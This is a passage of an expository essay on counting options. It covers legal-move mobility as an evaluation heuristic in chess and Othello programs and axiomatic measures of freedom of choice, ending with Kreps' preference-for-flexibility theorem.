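If White has 33 legal moves and Black has 27, M is 6/60 = 0.1 and the value is 0.25, almost the same as for an extra pawn. But 0.086 of this is White's usual advantage, which the line gives even when mobility is equal, so the six extra moves are worth 0.17. A pawn is worth about 0.24, half the gap between +0.27 and −0.21. The six moves are therefore worth about 0.7 of a pawn, compared with 0.6 by Shannon's rough weight.

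The line can't hold for very lopsided positions, because it gives values above 1 when M is more than about 0.55.

Slater also tested how well M sorted games into White wins, draws and Black wins, which were almost equally common. He reported a misclassification rate of 89 points per hundred for random sorting, 63 for sorting by M at move 20, and 55 for sorting by M and material together. A random guess among three equally likely results is wrong only 67 times in a hundred, but the rate would be 89 if confusing a win with a loss counted as two points and any other error as one. Of the nine equally likely pairs of guess and result, four would then score one point and two would score two, for a total of 8 points per 9 games. Slater doesn't explain his scoring, so this is an inference. If it is right, sorting by M removed 29% of the error. Against a baseline of 67, it would have removed only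 6%.

Slater called the efficiency of this method "rather low". He doubted that anyone could improve it much, because masters often lose or draw positions they should have won. In the games annotated by world champion Alexander Alekhine, such errors alone came to about 40 points per hundred.

A larger sample also showed a link between mobility and winning. In *How to Extract Relevant Knowledge from Grandmaster Games* (1987), Dap Hartmann analysed 60,177 positions and found that several definitions of mobility, including the number of legal moves, squares attacked and distinct squares attacked, were all highly correlated. *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) summarises his main result as a strong correlation between a player's choices per move and the share of games won. It adds that Hartmann and his predecessors summarised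 individual moves and did not directly test whether players win by keeping their mobility high over several moves in a row.

### Turing's shirts

Slater concluded that a program might play tolerable strategic chess if it handled immediate tactics and otherwise maximised the difference between its own mobility and its opponent's over a series of moves. Some of his audience at the London symposium disagreed, and their remarks appear in MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing's *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*.

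Alan Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who was ahead in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He compared this reasoning to collecting statistics on the laundry of men in various positions and deciding that the way to get ahead in life was to send a lot of shirts to the wash each week.

The masters in Slater's sample developed their pieces and attacked weak points, and their mobility rose as a result, without their trying to maximise M. A program that maximises M directly will also choose moves that raise it for no good reason. Suppose White moves first and Black's reply doesn't affect White's available moves. White will have 30 legal moves next turn after advancing the king's pawn by either one square or two, and 28 after advancing the queen's pawn by two. A program that maximised its next count would rate the two king's pawn moves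 equally, although masters nearly always choose the two-square advance. It would never open with the queen's pawn, one of the most common first moves in master play.

Slater had proposed looking further ahead than this, but Turing thought foreseeing mobility many moves in advance was not feasible. The statistician I. J. Good objected that mobility might be enough to judge a quiet position but took too little account of tactics. He thought a good machine would have to analyse all the forcing lines. F. L. Stumpers, who had discussed the subject with the former world champion Max Euwe, pointed to changes in how masters played. In the 1920s, Euwe, Alekhine and Richard Réti had shown that mobility and space also bring responsibilities. In Alekhine's Defence, a knight moves around the board without increasing its side's mobility.

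Slater agreed with Good about tactics. He took Turing to be suggesting that strategic advantage causes mobility rather than the other way round, and replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage.

This reply does not settle the matter. If mobility comes first, the later signs can't have caused it, but good play could have caused both. A stronger player may develop pieces quickly, which raises mobility, and then win because those pieces are on good squares. To find out whether mobility is a good target, one has to give a program that target and see whether it wins more games. Turing made a similar recommendation at the same meeting, to write down a fixed set of rules for choosing moves and play by them with a board, pencil and paper.

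### Positions where the count fails

Slater argued that mobility is fundamental because checkmate leaves the opponent with no legal moves. Stalemate does too, but it is a draw, so a program that only tried to take away its opponent's moves could turn a winning position into a draw.

The count can also fail when a player still has several moves. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5, with no other pieces on the board. The pawns block each other, and each king defends its own pawn while attacking the other one. Whoever has to move has five legal moves, all of which take the king away from its pawn, so that player loses the pawn and then the game. Chess players call this *zugzwang*, when a player would be fine if they didn't have to move. Each side has a mobility of five, so M is zero, but the result depends entirely on whose turn it is.

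A player in zugzwang has one option too few, the option to pass, rather than too many. Shannon used this option to prove that, if chess allowed passing, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position and so has no winning move either. The proof doesn't work for real chess, where a player has to move.

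### Othello: moves now and moves later

Mobility became more important in programs for Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The player with more discs at the end wins.

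Trying to have the most discs throughout the game is a poor strategy in Othello. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981) describes a game in which Rosenbloom's program, Iago, was behind 32 discs to 2 after thirty moves. Its opponent, a program called The Moor, had almost no freedom in choosing its moves. Iago kept leaving it only a few bad moves and won 51 to 13.

Iago's measure of current mobility is close to Slater's M. If p is the program's count and o is the opponent's, the score is

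1000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2)

with any fraction dropped. A lead of 4 to 1 scores 428, while a lead of 15 to 11 scores 142. Shannon's plain difference would rank them the other way round, since 15 − 11 is larger than 4 − 1. The counts also give extra weight to squares that only one player can use, because the other player can't take them first.

A second component, *potential mobility*, estimates future moves. A player can move only next to an opponent's disc, so Iago counts the opponent's discs that border empty squares, the empty squares that border the opponent's discs, and the total number of contacts between the two. When Rosenbloom analysed a 1980 world championship game, a peak in potential mobility came before every lead in legal moves. Mimura led early in potential mobility but never turned it into a lead in legal moves, and lost the game.

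Iago gave control of the edges much more weight than either kind of mobility. With all components on the same scale, the weights at move 30 were 499 for control of the edges, 105 for current mobility and 99 for potential mobility. Mobility was useful mainly because a player who runs short of safe moves has to give up the corners, where discs can't be recaptured. Rosenbloom chose the initial weights by judgement, then tried a few variations by having versions of Iago play one another. Such games test mobility as a target more directly than Slater's statistics did, because they measure whether a program wins more often when it gives mobility more weight.

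Iago won all eight of its games at a tournament for twenty Othello programs in January 1981. An earlier version, which gave each square a value, had come fifth out of eight the year before and lost to both human entrants. Rosenbloom changed other parts of the program between the two events, so the improvement can't all be due to mobility, meaning keeping more moves available.

One of Iago's eight wins was lucky. It was heading for a 34–30 defeat against a program called Aldaron until Aldaron made a mistake on the second-to-last move. At move 42, Iago had eleven legal moves, but seven of them gave up a corner immediately. Its evaluation had stayed positive until move 40, partly because it counted bad moves the same as good ones. Rosenbloom proposed a second count that would leave out moves that give up a corner. But deciding which moves to leave out requires judging which outcomes are good,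 which a plain count of options was supposed to avoid.

### Mobility from the rules alone

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game it has never seen and has to play it soon afterwards. Nobody can tell it in advance that corners or queens matter, so a general measure like mobility is especially attractive. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, built programs that analyse the rules and construct their own scoring formula from three quantities:

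- Payoff, P, estimates the final result on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Control, C, is the difference between the players' numbers of legal moves, divided by the largest total that turned up in a sample of positions.
- Termination, T, is the probability that the game is about to end.

The value of a position is then

v = T × P + (1 − T) × [S_C × (50 + 50C) + S_P × P]

The weights S_C and S_P add up to 1 and depend on how gradually control and payoff change from one position to the next. Having more moves matters more when the game is likely to continue, and only the payoff matters when the game is about to end.

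Counting moves directly might be slow, so the program predicts control from simple features of the position, such as the number of pieces of each type. It fits the prediction to positions from randomly played games. In chess, the program found no useful payoff features in two hours of analysis, so its formula used only control. The table shows the weight it gave each piece and the piece's usual value.

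| Piece | Usual value | Weight for control | Weight rescaled so that a knight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 0.097 | 7.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 0.092 | 7.1 |
| Bishop | 3 | 0.042 | 3.2 |
| Knight | 3 | 0.039 | 3.0 |
| Pawn | 1 | 0.004 | 0.3 |

The order is nearly the same as the one chess players use, even though the program used only the number of moves each piece adds in random play. Much of a piece's usual value seems to come from its mobility. Pawns are the exception because they have few moves, and much of their value comes from the chance of becoming a queen later, which a count of present moves leaves out.

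The chess formula won every game against a version of the program that scored each position as if the game had ended there, but Clune admits that this opponent was poor at chess. In a variant of checkers where the same opponent was fairly good, a formula that gave control about twice the weight of payoff outscored it by an average of 59 to 41.

In Othello, the program found no gradually changing feature that predicted control, so its formula left out mobility. Counts of discs and their positions were poor predictors of the number of moves. The program still beat its opponent by 75 to 25 by valuing corners and edges. Mobility can still matter in Othello, and Rosenbloom called it the critical concern of the middle game. Clune's (2011) dissertation of the same title reports that his programs came first or second in an annual general game playing competition three years running, but those results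 are for whole programs and don't isolate the effect of counting moves.

### Random numbers that reward mobility

The clearest test of mobility as a target came from programs that did not count moves. In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, Beal and Smith (1994) scored positions with random numbers. The program played randomly when it searched one move deep, but it became much stronger as it searched deeper.

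Suppose that White has two possible moves. The first leaves Black two replies and the second leaves Black five. The program gives each of the seven resulting positions a random score and assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. Each position is equally likely to have the lowest of the seven scores, so there is a 5/7 (71%) chance that it is one of the five that follow the second move. In that case White chooses the first move, which restricts Black more. On White's later turns, having more moves helps White, because the highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The search therefore tends to choose lines in which White has many moves and Black has few.

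Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this. They say that one move *dominates* another if, at every later turn within the search, it leaves Black no more choices and White no fewer. A search with random scores is then at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move offer the same number of choices, which is only roughly true of real games. It also shows only which moves the search prefers, so concluding that those moves are good requires assuming that having more choices than the opponent is an advantage in the game being played.

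Beal and Smith's matches provide evidence for that assumption in chess. A deeper search could also help a program by finding checkmates, so they compared programs that searched to the same depth, one giving unfinished positions random scores and the other scoring them all as zero. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes a further test in which both programs counted material and one also added a random number worth less than a pawn. The program with random numbers scored 63% when both searched five *plies* (single moves by either side), and 97% when both played out any captures before counting material.

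This partly answers Turing's objection. The random numbers changed how a program chose its moves, and it won more often. But the program put material first and compared positions several moves ahead, after the opponent's best replies, whereas Turing had warned against maximising the next count of moves. Its opponents were weak by the standards of serious chess programs, so the result doesn't show how much mobility would add to a strong evaluation.

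### Learned evaluations

Counting legal moves takes time that a program could spend searching deeper. In Iago, counting one player's moves took 3.4 milliseconds per position, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for all the other calculations in the evaluation. Rosenbloom reduced this time by doing part of the counting earlier in the search. *LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002) describes a later Othello program that at first quickly approximated current and potential mobility from lines of squares. The features listed for its final version were tables of values for patterns of discs on lines, edges and corners, plus a simple parity measure. The program learned from millions of positions, and because legal moves in Othello depend on lines of discs, its tables could reflect mobility without a separate term for it.

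Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, used to have a handwritten scoring formula with bonuses for mobility, a more elaborate descendant of Shannon's. In version 16.1, its developers removed the formula and left the scoring entirely to neural networks. In Stockfish 18, they added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and in Stockfish 19 they removed redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. Threats are related to the attacked squares in some of Hartmann's definitions of mobility, so the network has some of the same information. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide how many extra moves are worth a pawn.

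## Can freedom of choice be measured by counting options?

A chess player wants more legal moves in order to win, but economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice compare people's options to find out who is freer. They also ask whether a new law makes people less free, even if everyone ends up with the same thing. They describe a person's situation by an option set, from which the person will choose exactly one element. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) explain in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that if sets are ranked by freedom alone, a choice between two things, such as {tea, coffee}, can rank above both {tea} and {coffee}, and {tea} and {coffee} can rank equally even if the person prefers one of the drinks.

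### Three axioms that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed how little one has to assume to end up counting. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if they offer the same. All sets are finite, and the ranking is transitive, so A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. The three axioms are:

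- No choice: {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. A person with one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- Second option: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets keeps their order.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is the one by cardinality, in which A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|.

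The proof first shows that sets of equal size tie. For sets with one option, this is the no-choice axiom. For sets with two options, such as {a, b} and {c, d}, adding b to both sides of {a} ∼ {c} gives {a, b} ∼ {b, c}, and adding c to both sides of {b} ∼ {d} gives {b, c} ∼ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ∼ {c, d}. Swapping options in this way extends the result from sets of n options to sets of n + 1.

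The last step is to show that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one. Suppose A = {f, g, h} and B has two options. The second-option axiom gives {f, g} ≻ {f}, and adding h to both sets preserves this ranking, so {f, g, h} ≻ {f, h}. Since {f, h} and B are the same size, they tie, and therefore A ≻ B. The same step works for every further option.

Each axiom is necessary. Without the no-choice axiom, one could give every option its own weight and add these up. Without the second-option axiom, one could declare all sets equal. Without independence, one could distinguish only between people who have a choice and people who have none.

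In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks sets of options in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. But they did not recommend the rule, which their own summary calls the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they thought of their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. The rule is too crude to accept, so at least one of the axioms that imply it must be rejected.

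The theorem also takes the list of options as given. The philosopher Hillel Steiner measured a person's freedom by n/(n + m), where n is the number of actions on a list that the person is free to take and m is the number that the person is not free to take. In work that Barberà and colleagues summarise, van Hees separated what is technically feasible for a person from what other people allow. Suppose one person could pursue ten careers but the law forbids four of them, and another could pursue only four, all legal. The first person is freer by the number of permitted careers (six against four), but the second is freer by the number of forbidden careers (none against four) and by the share permitted (100% against 60%). Van Hees gave axioms for all three measures.

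### A red car and a blue car

Pattanaik and Xu raised the best-known objection to their own rule. By the no-choice axiom, someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both also get a red car, independence implies that {train, red car} offers exactly as much freedom as {blue car, red car}, although the second person can still only drive. Pattanaik and Xu suggested giving up independence, because the value of a new option depends on how much it differs from the existing ones. The lamp with eight colours raised the same problem for empowerment.

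One remedy is to count groups of similar options. Pattanaik and Xu's later rule, from *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), treats any two options as either similar or not. It divides the set into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another, and counts the groups. The two cars make one group, and the train and the car make two. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, derives this rule by keeping the no-choice axiom and tying the others to similarity. Besides independence, the rule gives up the second-option axiom, since adding a blue car to a red one doesn't increase the number of groups. Its weakness is that similarity has no degrees, so, as van Hees points out, a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

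A second remedy measures how far apart the options are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) treats options as points in space and compares sets by their range, the region their points enclose. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside that region. The rule gives up only independence, but it undervalues options in the middle. If the options are political opinions on a scale from left to right, a country that permits only the two extremes has, by this measure, as much freedom of speech as one that permits every opinion, and more than a country that permits everything except the far right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted the first result, arguing that the most extreme permitted opinions mainly determine freedom of speech. She also gave axioms for rankings that combine range with the number of options.

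Both remedies need a judgement about similarity, and range needs actual distances. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, need only a ranking of pairs from most to least different. In their example, walking and train are the most different pair, followed by car and walking, bike and train, bike and car, car and train, and finally bike and walking. They compare two sets by the most different pair in each. The set {walking, train} then ranks above {bike, car, train}, which is plausible, but it also ties with the set of all four. Bervoets and Gravel admit that this gives the two most different options a kind of veto. Breaking ties by the second most different pair, then the third, would rank the full set above {walking, train}. But a large set would still rank below any pair that was even slightly more different than any two of its own options.

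To try to keep more of the original theorem, Van Hees replaced independence with a weaker axiom. If two sets of options, A and B, rank equally and an option x is added to both, the set that was farther from x should now rank higher. If A already ranked higher and x is at least as far from A as from B, A should still rank higher. This requires a distance between an option and a set, and the obvious choice is the distance to the set's nearest member.

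Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ∼ {4}. Adding the three-week holiday to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}, because three is two weeks away from one but only one week away from four. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of both new sets, so adding it gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first, {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Van Hees found a similar contradiction when he used the distance to the furthest member, and he could not repair the axiom with the other distances he tried.

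Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe give a weight to each attribute and score a set by the total weight of the attributes found in it, counting each attribute once, as Bervoets and Gravel describe. This method doesn't need distances between options and sets. Suppose being a car or a train has a weight of 3 and each colour has a weight of 1. Any single vehicle scores 4, a red car and a blue car score 5, and a blue train and a red car score 8. With these weights, the near-duplicate adds a little freedom and only independence fails. But somebody has to choose the attributes and give each an exact weight, and Bervoets and Gravel doubt that such precise numbers are available, even in biology.

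The philosopher Ian Carter denies that the diversity of a person's options affects how free they are.

### Hopping home

Amartya Sen objected to the other two axioms. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office, and compared being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk normally. The no-choice axiom implies that he has the same effective freedom in both cases, which he thought absurd. Permission to hop also adds little to the freedom of someone who may already walk, so the second-option axiom fails too.

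The mildest response is to give up only the no-choice axiom and weight the options. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derived such a rule by considering a society with a limited supply of options. They assumed that every extra option adds freedom and that reshuffling options among people can't make everybody freer. It follows that each option has a numerical weight and that a set's freedom is the sum of its options' weights. If walking has a weight of 3 and hopping has a weight of 1, {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}. But adding hopping to {walk} still increases freedom, and a second, identical-looking car adds its full weight.

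Another response is to count only the options that matter. Puppe called an option *essential* in a set if removing it would leave the person less free. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, ranks one set above another if it contains more of the options that are essential in the two sets combined. This is plain counting if every option is always essential. If only the best option in each set is essential, it becomes the economist's usual rule that a set is worth as much as its best element.

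The rule can rank sets of options in a circle. Suppose there are six ways home: walking, two bus routes and three styles of hopping. Everybody would rather walk than hop, but some people are too tired to walk and others get sick on buses. The styles of hopping are therefore essential only when walking isn't available. The three hops beat the two buses by three to two, the buses beat walking by two to one, and walking beats the hops by one to zero. Puppe and Xu proved that their rule is transitive only if the essential options in every set are the ones tied for best in some single ranking. They also note that the rule ignores how similar the options are.

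Another reply to Sen is to separate how much freedom a person has from what that freedom is worth. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) divides the literature along this line, and van Hees has argued that preferences matter only for the worth of freedom. On this view, counting could be a fair measure of the amount of freedom, and the person who may only hop is badly off for other reasons. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu combined the count with the quality of the best option to measure overall well-being. One of their rules compares the best options first and uses the count to break ties, and another does the reverse.

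Suppose the only ways home are walking, hopping and crawling, in that order of preference. The quality-first rule ranks {walk} above {hop, crawl}, and the count-first rule ranks it below. Dutta and Sen allow a trade-off by scoring each set with a weighted sum of two numbers, the number of possible options that are no better than the set's best option and the size of the set. With equal weights, {walk} scores 3 + 1 and {hop, crawl} scores 2 + 2, so they tie.

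### Whose preferences count?

If only the person's own preferences matter, someone who has no wish to travel loses no freedom when the government closes the border. Jones and Sugden (1982) instead considered the preferences a reasonable person might have in the same position. As Barberà and colleagues explain, Jones and Sugden call an option *significant* in a set if some reasonable person would prefer it to every other option there. Adding an option should increase freedom if the option is significant and leave it unchanged otherwise.

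These two principles contradict the no-choice axiom if there is even one pair of options that all reasonable people rank the same way. If they all prefer walking to hopping, then walking is a significant addition to {hop}, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Hopping is an insignificant addition to {walk}, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. Together these imply {walk} ≻ {hop}, but the no-choice axiom requires {walk} ∼ {hop}.

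Which principle to give up depends on why freedom is valuable. If it is valuable because it helps people get what they want, the no-choice axiom should go, as Sen thought. But John Stuart Mill argued that choosing develops a person's abilities. Sugden pointed out that, on Mill's view, a significant new option could reduce freedom. A graduate deciding among three good jobs has to think hard, but she no longer has to if she gets a fourth offer that is obviously better.

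Pattanaik and Xu (1998) kept the no-choice axiom and counted the options in each set that are best for at least one reasonable person. In the example above, {walk, hop} then scores 1, the same as {hop}, so the rule violates the second-option axiom. It also violates independence, and adding an option can lower a set's score. Someone who can hop home in three styles scores 3, because each style is best for some reasonable person, but the score falls to 1 if that person can also walk. Bervoets and Gravel think that adding an option should never reduce freedom, so they count this against the rule and against their own diversity-based version of it. Pattanaik and Xu proposed a second rule, which first removes any option that every reasonable person would rank below something in the other set. That rule puts walking above three hops, but with the buses included it produces the same circular ranking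 as counting essential options.

James Foster's rule avoids the circle. A set scores one point for each possible option, whether or not the set contains it, that no reasonable person would prefer to everything in the set. Walking scores 4 (itself and the three hops), the three hops score 3, and the two buses score 2. The order is transitive, and an extra option never lowers the score. But the rule violates all three axioms, and the score depends on things a person can't do. If somebody invented ten more styles of hopping, walking would score 14, although a person who could only walk would be no freer.

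All of these rules need a list of reasonable preferences, which Jones and Sugden take as given. One could use the preferences people in the society actually have, but then banning a religion that nobody yet practises might not reduce freedom. One could also use the preferences the person may have in future, which are a separate reason for wanting a larger set of options.

The table applies five of the rules to two sets of ways to get to work. The first set contains a car, hopping on the left leg and hopping on the right leg. The second contains a train and walking. The two hops are similar, and every reasonable person prefers any of the other options to hopping. In the weighted sum, each hop has a weight of 1 and every other option has a weight of 3.

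| Rule | Car and two hops | Train and walking | Axioms given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all options | 3 | 2 | none |
| Count groups of similar options | 2 | 2 | second option, independence |
| Add weights | 5 | 6 | no choice |
| Count options that are best for someone | 1 | 2 | second option, independence |
| Count essential options | 1 | 2 | all three, and transitivity |

Counting puts the first set ahead, similarity makes the sets equal, and the other rules put the second set ahead.

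In work on measuring inequality of opportunity, Ok studied what it would mean to make opportunities more equal by transferring some from a person who has more to one who has fewer. He showed that, under his conditions on such transfers, this idea can work only if option sets are ranked by cardinality, the number of options they contain. Barberà and colleagues find the conditions appealing and therefore consider the result discouraging for measuring inequality of opportunity.

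### Measuring the choices people make

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, measures freedom by the entropy of the shares of people who choose each option. With n equally popular options, the score is log₂ n bits. In the American presidential elections of 1860 and 1912, four candidates won substantial shares of the popular vote, and both elections scored 1.87 bits. The lowest score for a popular vote was 0.98, for Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964. But the very close election of 1960 scored only 1.03, so the measure depends much more on the number of serious candidates than on the closeness of the race.

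This is a measure of behaviour, like the entropy of an agent's visits to states. An option that nobody takes adds nothing to it, so it violates the second-option axiom. Suppes considers an open campaign that ends in a 90% to 10% vote, which scores 0.47 bits. He concedes that critics could reasonably look at the campaign instead of the result. But he expects the campaign and the result to agree in most cases, and election results give much better data. He also accepts that more freedom in this sense is not always desirable, since a vote split evenly among very many candidates could make a country hard to govern.

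Suppes's earlier *Maximizing freedom of decision* used axioms from the theory of quantities that add up, such as length, and assumed that every extra option increases freedom. Critics replied that an option might be available only formally and add no real diversity. Entropy gives no weight to options that nobody uses, but it ignores how similar the options are. An election split evenly between two candidates with nearly identical programmes has an entropy of one bit, as does one split evenly between two bitter opponents. Bervoets and Gravel make the same criticism of the entropy indices that biologists use, under which a world split evenly between two species of fly is as diverse as one split evenly between two very different animals.

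Suppes extended the measure to markets over time. If three sellers have equal shares, a single month's sales have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But if each customer stays with the same seller 77% of the time and otherwise switches to one of the other two at random, the entropy of each new purchase, given the previous one, is only about one bit. That is the same as if every customer tossed a coin to choose between two sellers. Loyalty therefore lowers the score, even if every customer could leave at any time.

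### When there are infinitely many options

A shopper who can buy any amount of bread and milk within a budget has infinitely many options, so counting can't tell a rich shopper from a poor one. Pattanaik and Xu proposed four properties for rankings of such sets. Barberà and colleagues report that any ranking with these properties orders sets by a numerical score, and the score of a set made of separate pieces is the sum of the pieces' scores. Volume is one such score. For two goods, it is the area of the budget triangle, I²/(2pq), where I is income and p and q are the prices.

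Volume satisfies the no-choice axiom because any single point has zero area, but it violates the second-option axiom because two points also have zero area. It also depends on which goods are on the list. If milk becomes impossible to buy, the triangle collapses into a line, and every shopper's measured freedom falls to zero, however much bread they can afford.

Two budget sets can also have the same area but suit different people. If bread costs 1 a loaf and milk costs 4 a litre, a shopper with an income of 100 can buy up to 100 loaves or 25 litres. If both cost 2, the shopper can buy up to 50 of either. Both budget sets have an area of 1,250, but someone who wants mainly bread would much rather have the first.

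Sen declined to compare sets like these. In his work on markets, one budget set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains everything in the other. He showed that under this rule, in a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand at prices everyone takes as given, no one can be given more freedom without someone else getting less. The result relies on leaving most pairs of budgets unranked. Yongsheng Xu gave an example in which it may fail under a ranking that compares more pairs.

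## Why prefer a larger set of options before knowing what one will want?

A person choosing a restaurant now for a dinner several weeks away may not know whether they will want steak or salad. A restaurant that serves both is better for them than one that serves only one, even though they will eat a single dish. They can prefer the larger menu without valuing freedom of choice in itself, because they don't yet know which dish they will want.

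*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) works out which choices among option sets can be explained by uncertainty about what one will want later. Economists often call an option set a *menu*. In Kreps's model, a person chooses a menu now and will later choose one item from it, but the model describes only the first choice.

### Three axioms and a dinner

Kreps starts with a finite list of options and a person's ranking of all the menus one could make from it. The symbols ≽ and ∼ now compare how much the person likes two menus, instead of how much freedom the menus offer. The axioms are:

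- Ordering: the person can compare any two menus, and the ranking is transitive.
- Preference for flexibility: if A contains everything in B, then A ≽ B.
- Submodularity: if A ∪ B ∼ A, then A ∪ B ∪ C ∼ A ∪ C for every menu C. If the options in B add nothing to a short menu, they still add nothing when the menu gets longer.

Someone who already knows what they will want also considers any combined menu A ∪ B exactly as good as the better of A and B. Kreps does not require this, so A ∪ B can be better than either.

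His theorem is that a ranking satisfies the three axioms exactly when one can find a finite list of possible future tastes, and a number U(b, s) for how much the person would enjoy item b under taste s, such that the ranking follows

V(A) = Σ over tastes s of [max over b in A of U(b, s)]

For each taste the person might turn out to have, they would pick the item on the menu they enjoy most. The value of the menu is the sum of their enjoyment of these picks. If the tastes are equally likely, this sum is proportional to the person's expected enjoyment.

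In the dinner example, suppose that the diner may be in one of two moods.

| Dish | Steak mood | Salad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 4 | 1 |
| Salad | 1 | 4 |
| Soup | 2 | 2 |

Steak alone is worth 4 + 1 = 5, and so is salad alone. A menu with both is worth 4 + 4 = 8. Adding soup to that menu doesn't change its value, because in either mood the diner would order something else. But adding soup to a menu with only steak raises its value from 5 to 6, because in a salad mood the diner would rather have soup than steak.

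### Building tastes from a ranking

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Adding items to a menu can't lower its best score in any mood, so the formula gives a preference for flexibility. If the items in B add nothing to A, then in every mood A already has something at least as good as anything in B. That remains true when other items are added to A, so the items in B still add nothing.

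For the other direction, one has to construct tastes from the ranking alone. A menu is *full* if adding any missing option would improve it. Adding every option that doesn't improve a menu makes it full. By submodularity, these options still don't improve the menu after others are added, so the full version ranks equally with the original.

Each full menu F, except the one that lists everything, gets a taste under which items outside F are worth w(F) and items in F are worth 0. A menu A then fails to provide w(F) exactly when F contains all of A.

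The remaining step is to set the weights, starting with the best full menus and working down. A full menu must rank strictly above any smaller full menu it contains, since otherwise its extra items would add nothing to the smaller one, which would then not be full. The weights of all the larger full menus that contain F are therefore set before w(F). One can then choose positive weights for F and the full menus tied with it so that they all have the same total loss, greater than that of any better menu. Any other menu has the same loss as its full version, so all the menus are ranked correctly.

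In the dinner example, every menu is full except {steak, salad}, because soup adds nothing to it. Leaving out the menu with all three dishes gives five full menus and therefore five tastes: for steak only, for salad only, for steak or soup, for salad or soup, and for steak or salad. A weight of 1 for each taste is enough.

| Menu | Value with two moods | Value with five yes-or-no tastes |
|---|---|---|
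| Soup | 4 | 2 |
| Steak | 5 | 3 |
| Salad | 5 | 3 |
| Steak, soup | 6 | 4 |
| Salad, soup | 6 | 4 |
| Steak, salad | 8 | 5 |
| Steak, salad, soup | 8 | 5 |

The numbers differ, but the order is the same.

### When a menu is worth the number of items on it

Suppose there is one taste for each item, and each taste has weight 1 and assigns a value of 1 to its item and 0 to everything else. Kreps's formula then gives V(A) = |A|, the number of items on the menu, so Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule is a special case of Kreps's formula.

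If the weights are unequal, counting options can rank menus incorrectly. Suppose the taste for steak is worth 3 and the tastes for salad and soup are worth 1 each. Then {steak} scores 3 and {salad, soup} scores 2, so the smaller menu scores higher. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derived this weighted sum as a measure of freedom of choice.

The count also fails if several items satisfy the same taste. Suppose a car of any colour satisfies one taste and a train satisfies the other. Then {red car, blue car} scores 1 and {red car, train} scores 2, so the score is the number of groups of similar options. If each taste is satisfied by anything with a certain attribute, the formula gives the total weight of the attributes found on the menu, as in Nehring and Puppe's method. All the tastes in the proof above are of this type, so some choice of attributes and positive weights will reproduce any ranking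 that satisfies Kreps's axioms.

A person who ranks menus by size because they value freedom for its own sake also satisfies all three axioms. They choose among menus just as someone would who cares only about dinner and has an equally strong taste for each dish. Kreps therefore claims that people who satisfy the axioms choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The theorem doesn't establish that they are uncertain, or that uncertainty is why they like larger menus. It also gives no argument for preferring larger menus, because that preference is one of its axioms. A person who expects to be tempted may reject that axiom.

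### A diner who expects the worst

Submodularity is the least obvious of the axioms, and a cautious person might violate it. Suppose the diner has the same two moods but judges each menu by the mood in which it would serve them worst. Steak alone is now worth 1, because the diner may want salad, and soup alone is worth 2. Adding steak to {soup} changes nothing, because soup is still the best dish for a salad mood. But adding steak to {soup, salad} raises its value from 2 to 4. Steak adds more to the longer menu than to the shorter one, which violates submodularity, although a larger menu is still never worse.

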